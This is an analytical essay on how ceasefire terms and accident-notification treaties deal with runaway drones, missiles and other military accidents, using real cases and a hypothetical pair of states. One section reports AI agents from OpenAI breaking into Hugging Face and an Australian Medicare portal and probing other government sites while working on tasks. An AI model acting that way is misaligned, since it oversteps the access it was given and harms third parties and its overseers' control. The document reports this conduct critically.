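The Ukrainian measures would have made it hard for either side to stop a runaway drone. The owner could not have fired at it or sent an aircraft after it, and the other side might not have been able to fire either. The OSCE text defines an offensive operation as an attempt to change the position of troops, or a movement of "armed persons" towards the adversary, so a drone, which carries nobody, might not count. Even if it did, an officer who saw it coming would have needed an order from the leadership, which first had to try the coordination centre. Nobody could have done all that in 400 seconds. In practice the officer would probably have shot and claimed self-defence,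 which the measures do not mention.

The measures also required each side to discipline those who broke the ceasefire. Discipline works for a sniper who ignores orders, but after a malfunction nobody may be at fault. A government under pressure to name a culprit might then pick an innocent technician. Grounding the faulty aircraft would be more useful.

The strict text did not prevent violations. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA President concerned over ceasefire violations in Eastern Ukraine* (2020) shows that the assembly's president was expressing concern about violations in the Donetsk region by 31 July, four days after the measures began. But the breaches did not destroy the ceasefire at once. In October the chief monitor reported a reduction in violence and credited political will, according to the OSCE's *Political will can yield concrete results* (2020). This is mildly encouraging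 for State A because it suggests that two hostile forces can absorb some breaches if their leaders want to. The monitoring mission closed in 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion.

### Drones over Lebanon

The Lebanese texts ban attacks, but not all firing. Under the 2024 terms, Israel could shoot down its own runaway drone over Israel, or even over Lebanon, and argue that it had not struck a Lebanese target. Lebanon could still complain that Israel had violated its airspace. The texts leave the two sides to argue about what a drone may do, which is their weakness.

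On 26 October 2025, a patrol from UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon, brought down an Israeli drone near the Lebanese border village of Kfar Kila. A spokesperson told L'Orient Today that it was the first time UNIFIL soldiers had done so. UNIFIL said the drone had flown over the patrol in an "aggressive manner", whereas the Israeli military called the flight "routine intelligence-gathering activity", according to the BBC's *UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon shoots down Israeli drone*.

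Another Israeli drone then dropped a grenade close to the patrol, and a tank fired a shot towards the peacekeepers, according to UNIFIL (2025). Nobody was hurt. The Israeli military said its forces had dropped the grenade near the crash site and had not directed any fire at UNIFIL (Israel Hayom, 2025). If the grenade was meant to keep people away from the wreck, the peacekeepers nearby could hardly have known that.

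UNIFIL said that the Israeli actions violated Security Council Resolution 1701, which the 2024 terms were meant to carry out, and Israel said that the shootdown violated it, as reported in Ynet's *UN peacekeepers down Israeli drone in Lebanon; Jerusalem says mandate breached*. The incident shows that the two sides had no agreed rule about flying a surveillance drone near a patrol or about bringing one down. It doesn't show how they would treat a fault, because the drone was working normally. The Israeli military sent the matter to its coordination channels with the UN force, which at least gave both sides a way to discuss the dispute.

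The 2026 arrangements leave even less room for accidental fire. A joint statement in early June made the ceasefire "contingent on a complete cessation of Hezbollah fire", according to Arab News' *Conditional ceasefire and ‘pilot zones’* (2026). Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group, is not a party to the later framework, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel and Lebanon sign framework agreement with U.S* (2026) notes. Read literally, the June condition would fail if one Hezbollah drone flew off course and exploded, even if neither Hezbollah nor the Lebanese government intended it. A breakdown could also spread to Iran's own war, because Iran had insisted in April that any truce in that war must halt the fighting in Lebanon too, according to the American foreign-policy institute CFR (2026).

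Armies do not always enforce such conditions literally. In late July the Israeli military accused Hezbollah of a "blatant violation of the ceasefire" after a drone attack on an Israeli vehicle in southern Lebanon (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Israel Army Accuses Hezbollah of Truce Violation, Launching Drone in South Lebanon*, 2026). In August, on the regional commander's orders, it at first concealed another drone attack, according to Yehoshua's *Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* (2026). That attack caused no casualties or damage. Whatever the commander's motive, a government faces less pressure to retaliate for an incident the public hasn't heard about. If an army can keep quiet about a deliberate attack, it can presumably overlook an accident, at least until someone discloses it.

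Israeli drones were meanwhile still flying over Lebanon. On 13 November, Naharnet's *Low-flying drones buzz Beirut as Israeli shelling targets southern towns* (2026) reported them over the capital "for another day in a row". Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026) reported that on 30 November Lebanese media called further flights and airstrikes a breach of the ceasefire. Frequent flights could make one stray drone seem unremarkable, but they also make an honest report of a malfunction harder to believe, because the observing state has for weeks watched the owner send similar aircraft deliberately.

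### State A and State B under two ceasefire texts

Suppose the ceasefire between State A and State B bans all firing and all military flights within 10 km of the line. State A's drone is patrolling legally, 20 km from the line, when it loses its link and turns towards State B at 180 km/h.

**With no malfunction clause**, the drone breaks the ceasefire when it enters the 10 km strip, 3 minutes 20 seconds after the link fails. The fighter needs two and a half minutes to catch up, so State A would have to send it within 50 seconds of the failure to shoot the drone down before then. That leaves almost no time to see whether the link will recover. State A cannot also keep the fighter out of the strip. The fighter needs 3.7 km to turn, so it would have to catch the drone 13.7 km from the line, and State A would have to send it 24 seconds before the link failed.

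If State A does nothing, it will be responsible for a drone that nobody meant to send into the strip and then over the line. If it intervenes, it may prevent the crossing, but it will deliberately add a forbidden flight and a forbidden shot. A cautious officer might therefore wait. If State A does shoot, State B's monitors will correctly report three violations that occurred within about a minute, and a politician in State B who always opposed the ceasefire will have a respectable argument for denouncing it under Article 40.

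If the ceasefire agreement has a malfunction clause, State A must report the fault immediately and may then use a fighter and a missile against its own drone on its own side of the line. State B may shoot the drone if it crosses. Neither side may treat a reported malfunction as grounds for ending the ceasefire until a joint commission has examined it.

State A calls after one minute and sends the fighter after the drone at two minutes. The message reaches a responsible officer in State B at three minutes, which is 20 seconds before the drone enters the strip. The fighter destroys the drone at four and a half minutes, 6.5 km short of the line. The same physical events might have happened without the clause, but with it State A's officers do not have to choose between obeying the ceasefire and protecting it, and State B's officers know which flight and shot to expect.

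The clause also requires the commission to check whether the drone really malfunctioned and whether State A reported it in time, rather than record a violation once it confirms that State A fired in the strip. State A might lie about the fault to excuse a deliberate probe, so the commission would need access to evidence. UN DPPA notes that monitoring bodies often let their lower levels decide disputes, to settle them quickly and prevent escalation, and send only unresolved ones to a higher committee. A wreck on State A's side of the line, with nobody hurt, is a good candidate for a local decision.

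The clause helps less if the drone fires before the fighter reaches it. If the drone kills three of State B's soldiers, State B's government will face demands for revenge regardless of the commission's timetable, and it may conclude that no clause could have been meant to cover this. State A would then do better to offer compensation in its next call than to argue that the violation was not serious.

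## Existing duties to report an accident, tested on real accidents

The clause requiring State A to telephone within a minute is invented, but several real agreements already require a state to tell a rival or neighbour about an accident. Their negotiators were thinking of nuclear weapons, reactors and lost pilots. Few of the agreements cover an uncrewed drone carrying a conventional missile, and whether one does sometimes depends on a word or two.

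### Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement in September 1971. It requires each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They must also report unidentified objects detected by their early-warning systems and missile launches planned in the other's direction (Russia Matters, *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*). Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline set up in 1963.

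Unlike the later agreements, this one also requires the owner of the weapon to make every effort immediately to render it harmless or destroy it without causing damage. The owner must also send a message at once, so the other side should hear about the fault at about the time it sees the attempt to stop the weapon. But the owner promises only to try, and armed ballistic missiles generally carry no device for destroying them in flight. The agreement gives neither side a right to enter the other's territory to disable or destroy the weapon.

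If State A and State B had such an agreement, State A would not have to call about its drone, because the drone's missile is conventional. But State B cannot see what is inside the missile, and may fear that it is nuclear if State A also flies that type of aircraft with nuclear weapons. State A's duty still depends on what is actually on board. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, the 1971 agreement allows each side to inform the other but requires only that both act in ways the other is less likely to misinterpret. The agreement has no end date, Russia took over the Soviet obligations, and neither government appears to have renounced it.

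The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement fits the case of a stray drone much more closely. The heads of the American and Soviet armed forces signed it in Moscow on 12 June 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. It covers four peacetime hazards between forces operating near each other, including entry into the other side's territory by mistake or through force majeure (United Nations, *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities*, 1989). The two sides must resolve any such incident without threatening or using force. Officials said at the time that the agreement was not aimed at incidents like the Soviet Union's 1983 downing of a South Korean airliner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

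Which side must try to make contact depends on why the aircraft is crossing the border. If a storm or a breakdown is forcing it across, the crew must keep trying to contact the host state, which must answer with instructions and whatever help it can give. If the crew is lost, it may not know it has strayed, so the host must keep trying to alert it. The crew must then leave or go to a place the host designates. There the host must protect the crew's equipment, help with repairs so that the crew can go home, and let the crew contact its embassy.

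These terms are generous, and State A would be glad to get its drone back under them. But the emergency duty to call falls on personnel who are aware that they themselves may enter the other side's territory, and State A's operators are in a control station well behind the line. The drone counts as equipment, which includes any military aircraft, but the agreement deals with personnel and equipment entering together. State B could reasonably argue that remote operators are the drone's crew in every way that matters. State A could reply that nobody entered, so nobody had to call. The contact procedure also assumes that someone on board can hear a radio or see a signal. The procedure would still help in one respect, because State B might know where the drone was when State A did not.

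The agreement would also limit State A's use of jamming. If one side detects harmful interference with its command networks, it may tell the other, which must quickly end the interference if it finds that its own forces are causing it. State A might therefore have to stop jamming its runaway drone while the drone was still flying, because the jamming also disrupted State B's command networks.

Either government can leave the agreement on six months' notice, but neither appears to have done so. It provides for a joint military commission that meets at least once a year, though such meetings seem unlikely given the present state of relations. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists similar agreements with Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic.

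### The Vienna Document and the nuclear accident convention

The Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures dating from 1990, now binds all 57 OSCE states politically but not legally. Paragraph 17 of the text the OSCE published in 1994 covers "hazardous incidents of a military nature". The state whose forces are involved in such an incident should quickly give the other states the information it has. Any affected state may ask for clarification and is promised a prompt response. Each government also names a contact point for these incidents.

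Paragraph 17 does not mention nuclear weapons or crews, so it would cover State A's drone. Its wording also seems to cover the Ukrainian drones that strayed into Latvia and Finland in 2026, since all three countries belong to the OSCE. But the commitment is weak, because the owner state only "should" report, there is no deadline, and the document does not define a hazardous incident.

By 2016 no state had used the paragraph, and nobody had settled the format for a message under it, according to NATO (2016). Governments had many occasions to use it. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, counted more than 60 close military encounters between March 2014 and August 2015, and in November 2015 a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. States did use the neighbouring paragraph on unusual military activities, making 21 requests in 2014 after Ukraine invoked it.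 That paragraph allows 48 hours for a reply, while State A's drone reaches the line in under seven minutes.

A group of states led by Poland proposed adding time limits and explanatory meetings to paragraph 17 of the Vienna Document, but the 2011 edition is still current. Russia has largely stopped applying it since invading Ukraine in 2022. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states should draw on the document for new measures on military AI. Its network of contact points would be worth reusing, but adding AI to paragraph 17 would probably achieve little because no one invokes it.

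The United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) imposes a much stronger duty. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion. It requires a state to notify "forthwith" the International Atomic Energy Agency and any state that the accident may physically affect, giving its nature, time and place. The state can notify those states directly or through the agency.

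More detail must follow promptly, including the "assumed or established cause", how the accident may develop, and what protective measures the state is taking. The state has to supply only the facts it has at the time, so it cannot delay the initial message until it has finished investigating. It must add to those facts at intervals as the emergency develops, and its contact points must be available continuously. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

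The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report a release of radioactive material that crosses or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. State A's drone would trigger this duty only by crashing into something like a reactor or a waste store. A nuclear-powered drone could also trigger it, because the convention covers any reactor "wherever located". Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. The convention is still in operation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, and Kyrgyzstan joined in October 2025, according to the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

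### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars and have more rules for military accidents than most rivals. In April 1991 they agreed to notify each other of large exercises. A separate agreement that month, on airspace violations, requires combat aircraft, including reconnaissance aircraft, to stay at least 10 km from the other country's airspace. If an aircraft strays over the border, its country must investigate promptly and tell the other air force the results without delay. In 2005 they agreed to give at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

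The 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires the parties to notify each other immediately of a nuclear weapons accident that could cause radioactive fallout with adverse consequences for both sides, or create a risk of nuclear war. It limits this duty to accidents that may send significant radiation across the border or "have security implication for the other Party". The security condition matters because a stray nuclear missile could start a war without releasing radiation.

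Messages can go over the hotlines between the two foreign secretaries or between the two armies' directors general of military operations. Neither side may pass the information to a third country without consent, except where it concerns the environment, public health or safety. That should make it easier for an air force to be candid about an embarrassing accident. After an accident, each side must also try to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions, which would include anything it did to recover or destroy the weapon. Unlike the 1971 agreement, this one does not require the owner to destroy the weapon, only to minimise the radiological consequences.

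The 2007 agreement runs for five years at a time. The governments extended it in 2012 and again until 2022, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension* (2017). It is unclear whether they have extended it since. In April 2025, after an attack on tourists in Kashmir, Pakistan reserved the right to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, so neither side can safely assume that the other still considers itself bound.

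| Agreement | Who must tell whom | Trigger | What and how fast | Status in 2026 | Would it cover State A's drone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | The US and Russia tell each other | Possible nuclear detonation that risks nuclear war | The incident, immediately; the owner must also try to disarm or destroy the weapon | Apparently in force | No |
| Dangerous Military Activities, 1989 | A crew in trouble tells the other side; the other side alerts a lost crew | Accidental entry into the other's territory in peacetime | Circumstances of the entry; continuous attempts at contact | Apparently in force | Arguably, if remote operators count as its crew |
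| Vienna Document, paragraph 17 | The state whose forces are involved tells all OSCE states | "Hazardous incidents", undefined | Available information, quickly | Exists, but Russia largely ignores it | Yes, but not as a legal duty |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | The state where the accident belongs tells affected states and the atomic agency | Radioactive release that may cross a border | Nature, time and place at once; details and updates later | In force, 136 parties | No, unless it causes a release |
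| India–Pakistan airspace agreement, 1991 | The owner of the aircraft tells the other air force | Accidental violation of airspace | Results of an investigation, without delay | Doubtful | Probably, but only after the event |
| India–Pakistan missile test agreement, 2005 | The testing state tells the other | Planned ballistic missile test | Notice of the test, at least three days before | Doubtful | No |
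| India–Pakistan nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | The state with the accident tells the other | Nuclear weapon accident with radiation or security effects across the border | Relevant information, immediately | Doubtful | No |

State A may still have a duty to warn when no treaty applies. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned approaching ships about the mines in its waters. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, which never became a treaty, would require a state to notify its neighbour of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means it has. Given the ruling and the articles, it is hard to argue that State A could lawfully keep quiet while its armed drone flew towards a village in State B. But neither tells the officer on duty which number to call,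 how many minutes he has or what words to use.

### A fighter without a pilot, 1989

On 4 July 1989, 22 days after the two military chiefs met in Moscow, a Soviet MiG-23 fighter lost engine power just after take-off from a base in Poland. The pilot ejected. The engine then recovered, and the empty aircraft climbed and flew west on autopilot for about 900 km, across East Germany, West Germany and the Netherlands. American F-15s intercepted it and found nobody in the cockpit. They did not shoot it down over populated land. It ran out of fuel and crashed into a house near Kortrijk in Belgium, killing a teenager.

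The flight lasted more than an hour, and the Soviet Union gave no warning. Soviet officers reportedly assumed that the aircraft had fallen into the Baltic. Belgium's foreign minister, Mark Eyskens, complained about the lack of warning and said the Soviets had been slow to disclose whether the aircraft carried nuclear or toxic weapons. Belgium protested formally, and the Soviet Union later paid $685,000 in compensation.

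The new agreement was not yet in force, and might not have helped if it had been, because the MiG entered Belgium, which was not a party, and its crew was on the ground in Poland. The 1971 agreement did not apply either, because no nuclear weapon was involved, although NATO's air-defence officers could not be certain of that. The Vienna Document did not exist yet.

The F-15 pilots could see that the Soviet fighter's cockpit was empty, which explained why it was behaving oddly. An empty cockpit would not show that a drone was in trouble, because a drone never has anyone on board. The pilots also had most of an hour to work this out, and the countries below expected little harm from Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet Union. If Soviet officers had assumed that the aircraft was still flying until someone found the wreck, they could have warned NATO in the first few minutes.

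### An Indian drone in Chinese-controlled territory, 2017

In late 2017, an uncrewed Indian aircraft on a training flight lost contact with its ground station. Near Sikkim, it crossed the Line of Actual Control, the disputed boundary between Indian-held and Chinese-held territory, and crashed on the Chinese side. Both governments made the incident public on 7 December. A few months earlier, their troops had faced each other for about ten weeks at Doklam, close to the same stretch of border.

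India said its border personnel had immediately alerted their Chinese counterparts, under standard protocol, and asked for help finding the aircraft. It said the Chinese side had replied with the aircraft's location. Chinese officials publicly accused India of violating Chinese sovereignty and expressed strong dissatisfaction, but China did not shoot at anything or reinforce the border in response.

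None of the agreements in the table applies to India and China. The "standard protocol" was probably their border defence agreement of October 2013, in which each side promises to help the other locate people, livestock, vehicles and aerial vehicles that have crossed the line or may be crossing it. The negotiators may have had livestock in mind as much as drones, but the agreement suits a lost drone better than the major treaties do, because it applies even when there is no crew or nuclear weapon involved. The duty to help falls on the side that can find the aircraft, but the owner first has to admit the loss and ask for help.

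The case is only modest evidence that a prompt call works, because the drone was on a training flight, the area is remote and mountainous, and China had no reason to expect a wider attack that week. China also protested after getting the call, so a government that reports a fault may still face a protest, but it can reasonably hope that the response will go no further than a spokesman's statement.

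### India's accidental missile launch, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile from the north of the country. Pakistan's air force tracked it on radar for about seven minutes, roughly the time State A's drone takes to reach the line. The missile turned towards Pakistan, flew more than 100 km into the country and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead, and it damaged property but killed nobody.

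India did not call Pakistan about the launch. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March, and India acknowledged it only on 11 March, about two days after the launch. India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident deeply regrettable. Pakistan summoned India's senior diplomat in Islamabad, asked why India had not informed it at once, and demanded a joint investigation. India instead held its own inquiry and in August dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, which makes its original explanation look incomplete.

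Pakistan also reportedly prepared a retaliatory missile strike, then held back because something about the flight seemed wrong. The seven-minute flight gave India little time to notice the launch, confirm it and reach a Pakistani officer. But if the report is right, Pakistan's commanders were still considering retaliation after the impact, and an Indian message 20 minutes late could have reached them in time to affect their decision.

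Three agreements came near the accident, and on their wording India could argue that none of them applied:

- The 1991 airspace agreement concerns aircraft, and a cruise missile is not normally one. Even if it were, India would have owed Pakistan only the results of an investigation.
- The 2005 agreement concerns planned tests of ballistic missiles. This was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile.
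- The 2007 agreement concerns accidents with nuclear weapons. The BrahMos carries a conventional warhead in Indian service, as far as anyone outside the government knows, and this one carried none.

The phrase "security implication" in the 2007 text does not help Pakistan's case, because it only narrows which nuclear accidents a state must report. Yet an officer in Pakistan who saw a missile arriving from a nuclear-armed neighbour had good reason to fear a nuclear war, which the agreement exists to prevent. India had no duty under the agreement to call because its missile was harmless, but a call would have been valuable because Pakistan did not know that. A general duty to warn of danger might fill the gap, but Pakistan would have had to argue for it afterwards.

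India already had the hotlines named in the 2007 agreement and could have used them to report any accident, so the lack of a duty does not fully explain its silence. Officers may not have known at first where the missile had gone, or may have wanted an explanation before admitting anything. A clear obligation would at least have made the call a routine task for whoever was on duty, rather than an embarrassing decision for a minister.

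### OpenAI's agents in 2026

Notice of accidents involving software agents also came late in 2026. AI models belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 9 and 13 July, according to *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (2026), a report by Cable, Chiu and colleagues for the research lab Transluce. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test that effectively invited the models to show their hacking skills, according to Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. OpenAI's explanation was in the news by 22 July, nine days after the break-in ended.

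The Hugging Face case prompted OpenAI to review older activity, and in August it found that an agent had entered an Australian government system in June. While working on a question about medical spending, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

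Sources give different dates for the breach. Information Age puts it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, gave the date as 18 June. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake.

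OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, by email on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts a delay of 84 days from 18 June. The email concerned the Medicare portal, although some accounts attach the delay to the failed attempt on the health institute. Albanese said that the company had taken "way too long" and that the manner of the notice was also unacceptable. An inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing.

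Two different failures account for the 84 days. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for about the first 55 days; its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. A duty to report would not have shortened that period, although better monitoring might have. For the remaining 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said it had meant to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The 1986 nuclear convention addresses the temptation to wait for a full account by requiring a short message at once and the details later.

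The notice was also slow to reach the right people. OpenAI emailed it at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday to an address where members of the public report security problems. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. OpenAI could have chosen a more suitable recipient for news that its software had broken into a government computer. But Services Australia also checked the inbox only once a day, although its security centre worked around the clock. If State A's warning went unread for 36 hours, the drone would arrive long before anyone saw the message.

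None of the agreements in the table required anyone to tell Australia. OpenAI is a private company, the agent was not acting for the American government, and nothing radioactive or nuclear was involved. The draft articles on cross-border harm concern physical consequences, and the intrusion into a statistics portal had none. The American government might have had a due diligence obligation to warn Australia if it had known about the breach, but no public evidence shows that it did. Voluntary UN norms from 2015 encourage states to share information about software weaknesses, but they don't oblige a government or a company to report its own runaway program. Australia's complaint therefore rests on its domestic law and ordinary decency. The 1986 convention would have applied to a leak from a company's reactor in the United States, because it requires states to report their companies' accidents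 as well as their own.

The failed attempts raise the harder question of whether an owner should report a near miss. Cable and colleagues date agents' attempts on the Australian health institute to 20 and 21 June, just after the Medicare breach. They also found attempts on an American university and a public data site in May, and OpenAI confirmed all three. They published their findings on 23 September, about three months after the attempts on the institute. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described failed attempts on an American education database and Canada's national archive. They found no case in their data of agents reaching information that was not already public.

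Reporting every probe by an agent would overwhelm the people who read the reports, and most probes cause no harm. But a foreign security team that discovers an unreported probe cannot tell whether it came from a malfunctioning agent or a spy. The older agreements already provide for some warnings before harm occurs. The 1989 agreement applies to a crew that *may* enter foreign territory, and the 1986 convention to a release of radiation that is *likely*. Either standard would suit State A's drone, whose course and speed show where it will be in six minutes. An agent may give no comparable sign before it tries to enter a foreign system.

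## Incidents-at-sea agreements and their extension to uncrewed vehicles

A duty to report helps only when somebody in State A knows what has gone wrong and whom to call. Navies whose ships meet frequently also have agreed rules for operating near each other, which work faster. When two captains follow the same rules, each can judge from the other ship's movements whether something is wrong, without contacting a capital. The best-known of these rules are in an agreement that the American and Soviet navies reached in 1972. The main proposals for managing encounters between drones borrow from it.

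### The collisions behind the 1972 agreement

Earlier in the Cold War, some of the Soviet vessels that collided with American ships were intelligence trawlers. They were unarmed, so a collision was unlikely to lead to a fight, according to Air University's review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler. The Soviet fleet grew in the second half of the 1960s, and warships began to play chicken with each other. Winkler blames this build-up for the collisions, unsafe flypasts and accidents of those years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*.

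On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* and the Soviet destroyer *Besslednyi* collided in the Sea of Japan. The Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* quotes a man who served on the *Besslednyi* a year later. He had never heard about the collision from his shipmates and suspected that a photograph of the moment before impact was fake. One sailor's doubts are weak evidence, but they suggest how differently two navies can remember an event when they don't routinely exchange reports.

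The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov and the US Navy Secretary, John Warner, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

### What the agreement requires

The terms, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, mostly require ordinary good seamanship. Ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations, and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. A ship that shadows another must keep a safe distance. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) adds that ships must remain "well clear" of each other by following the international collision regulations.

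The agreement also bans mock attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots may not practise attacks on them, perform aerobatics over them or drop hazardous objects nearby. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships. The ban makes sense because an officer who sees a launcher swing round cannot tell a mock attack from a real one until the launcher fires.

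Ships manoeuvring close together use accepted international signals, and they warn the other side's vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. Each navy should normally give three to five days' notice of any planned activity that could endanger shipping or aircraft. After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

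In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the *Harlan County* to the Barents Sea to watch a Soviet anti-submarine exercise. The Americans counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy then considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had already soured relations. Postponing the review would have been an understandable protest, but it would have delayed the one meeting where the two navies could discuss the violations in detail.

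### Evidence that it worked

The agreement made collisions and near-collisions between the two navies less frequent and less severe but did not end them, according to CNAS, which relies on Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article on the agreement, *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. John Lehman, then US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The agreement seems to have protected US-Soviet naval relations from the general hostility between the two countries. In 1983, the year the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, Lehman was still describing this part of the relationship as "getting better rather than worse". The improvement in relations between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s therefore probably doesn't fully explain the fall in collisions. Other governments thought the agreement worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral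 Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with agreements of this type.

Incidents still happened after the 1972 accord. Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, reports that Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. That is about seven a year. In 2016 a Russian fighter barrel-rolled around an American reconnaissance aircraft, and other Russian aircraft had recently buzzed an American destroyer. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) calls these "rare hiccups" in a 44-year accord. By then the two navies had held 40 annual reviews.

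The best-known failure, which is harder to interpret, occurred on 12 February 1988, when the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. They were exercising innocent passage, the right of ships to cross a coastal state's waters if they do no harm. A Soviet frigate deliberately bumped the *Yorktown* to push it out, causing minor damage, and a smaller frigate shouldered the *Caron*.

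CNAS cites Soviet shouldering in the 1980s as an example of states breaking such agreements when they become inconvenient. That is only partly fair for the Black Sea case, because the agreement covers the high seas and this collision took place in waters that the Soviet Union regarded as its own to police. The captains also understood each other. Their governments disagreed about the law, and they settled the dispute in 1989 with a joint statement on innocent passage. Rules for encounters do little to prevent a collision that one side wants. A runaway machine is an easier case in that respect, because State A doesn't want the collision either, but the machine may no longer be able to follow the rules.

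### The Pacific agreements of 2014

Twenty-one countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in April 2014. The code gives naval crews who meet by chance a common set of signals and precautions. It is voluntary, and China had opposed earlier drafts that seemed to give it legal standing. American and Chinese ships practised using it in December 2014.

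In 2014 the United States and China also signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in air and sea encounters, which refers to the code, and in 2015 they added a supplement on encounters between aircraft. Chinese warships have since passed dangerously close to American ones several times, which CNAS says the memorandum should have prevented. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, by Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine officer who also wrote the 2024 CNAS study, offers a possible partial explanation, arguing that Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk to discourage American operations near China.

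*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes any U.S.-China version of the 1972 agreement. It cites China's "broken promises" and intimidation of its neighbours, and adds that the collision regulations and regional arrangements already cover what such an agreement would. The first objection is serious, but the second is much weaker for uncrewed craft, which the existing texts mostly leave out.

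The 1972 agreement defines an aircraft as "manned", which mattered on 14 March 2023, when a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper over the Black Sea and brought it down. Russian pilots had dumped fuel and flown in front of it. According to War on the Rocks, this would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. CNAS doubts that any such agreement would have prevented the collision, because the Russians were interfering on purpose. If the agreement had covered the Reaper, the US Navy could at least have made a formal complaint and raised the collision at the next review.

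The Pacific texts have similar gaps. Both appear to exclude uncrewed vessels from their definition of a warship. The memorandum advises commanders against shining lasers at people, but doesn't advise them against blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. It also forbids either side to board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent, but State A probably couldn't invoke that rule to protect a drifting uncrewed boat.

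### Two red lights

Sailors already have a way to signal that a vessel cannot steer. The collision regulations call a vessel *not under command* if some exceptional circumstance prevents it from manoeuvring as the rules require and so from keeping out of another vessel's way. It shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls in the same arrangement by day. In fog it sounds one long blast and two short ones at least every two minutes. Other vessels must keep clear. The signal is not a call for help and does not indicate who was at fault for the breakdown.

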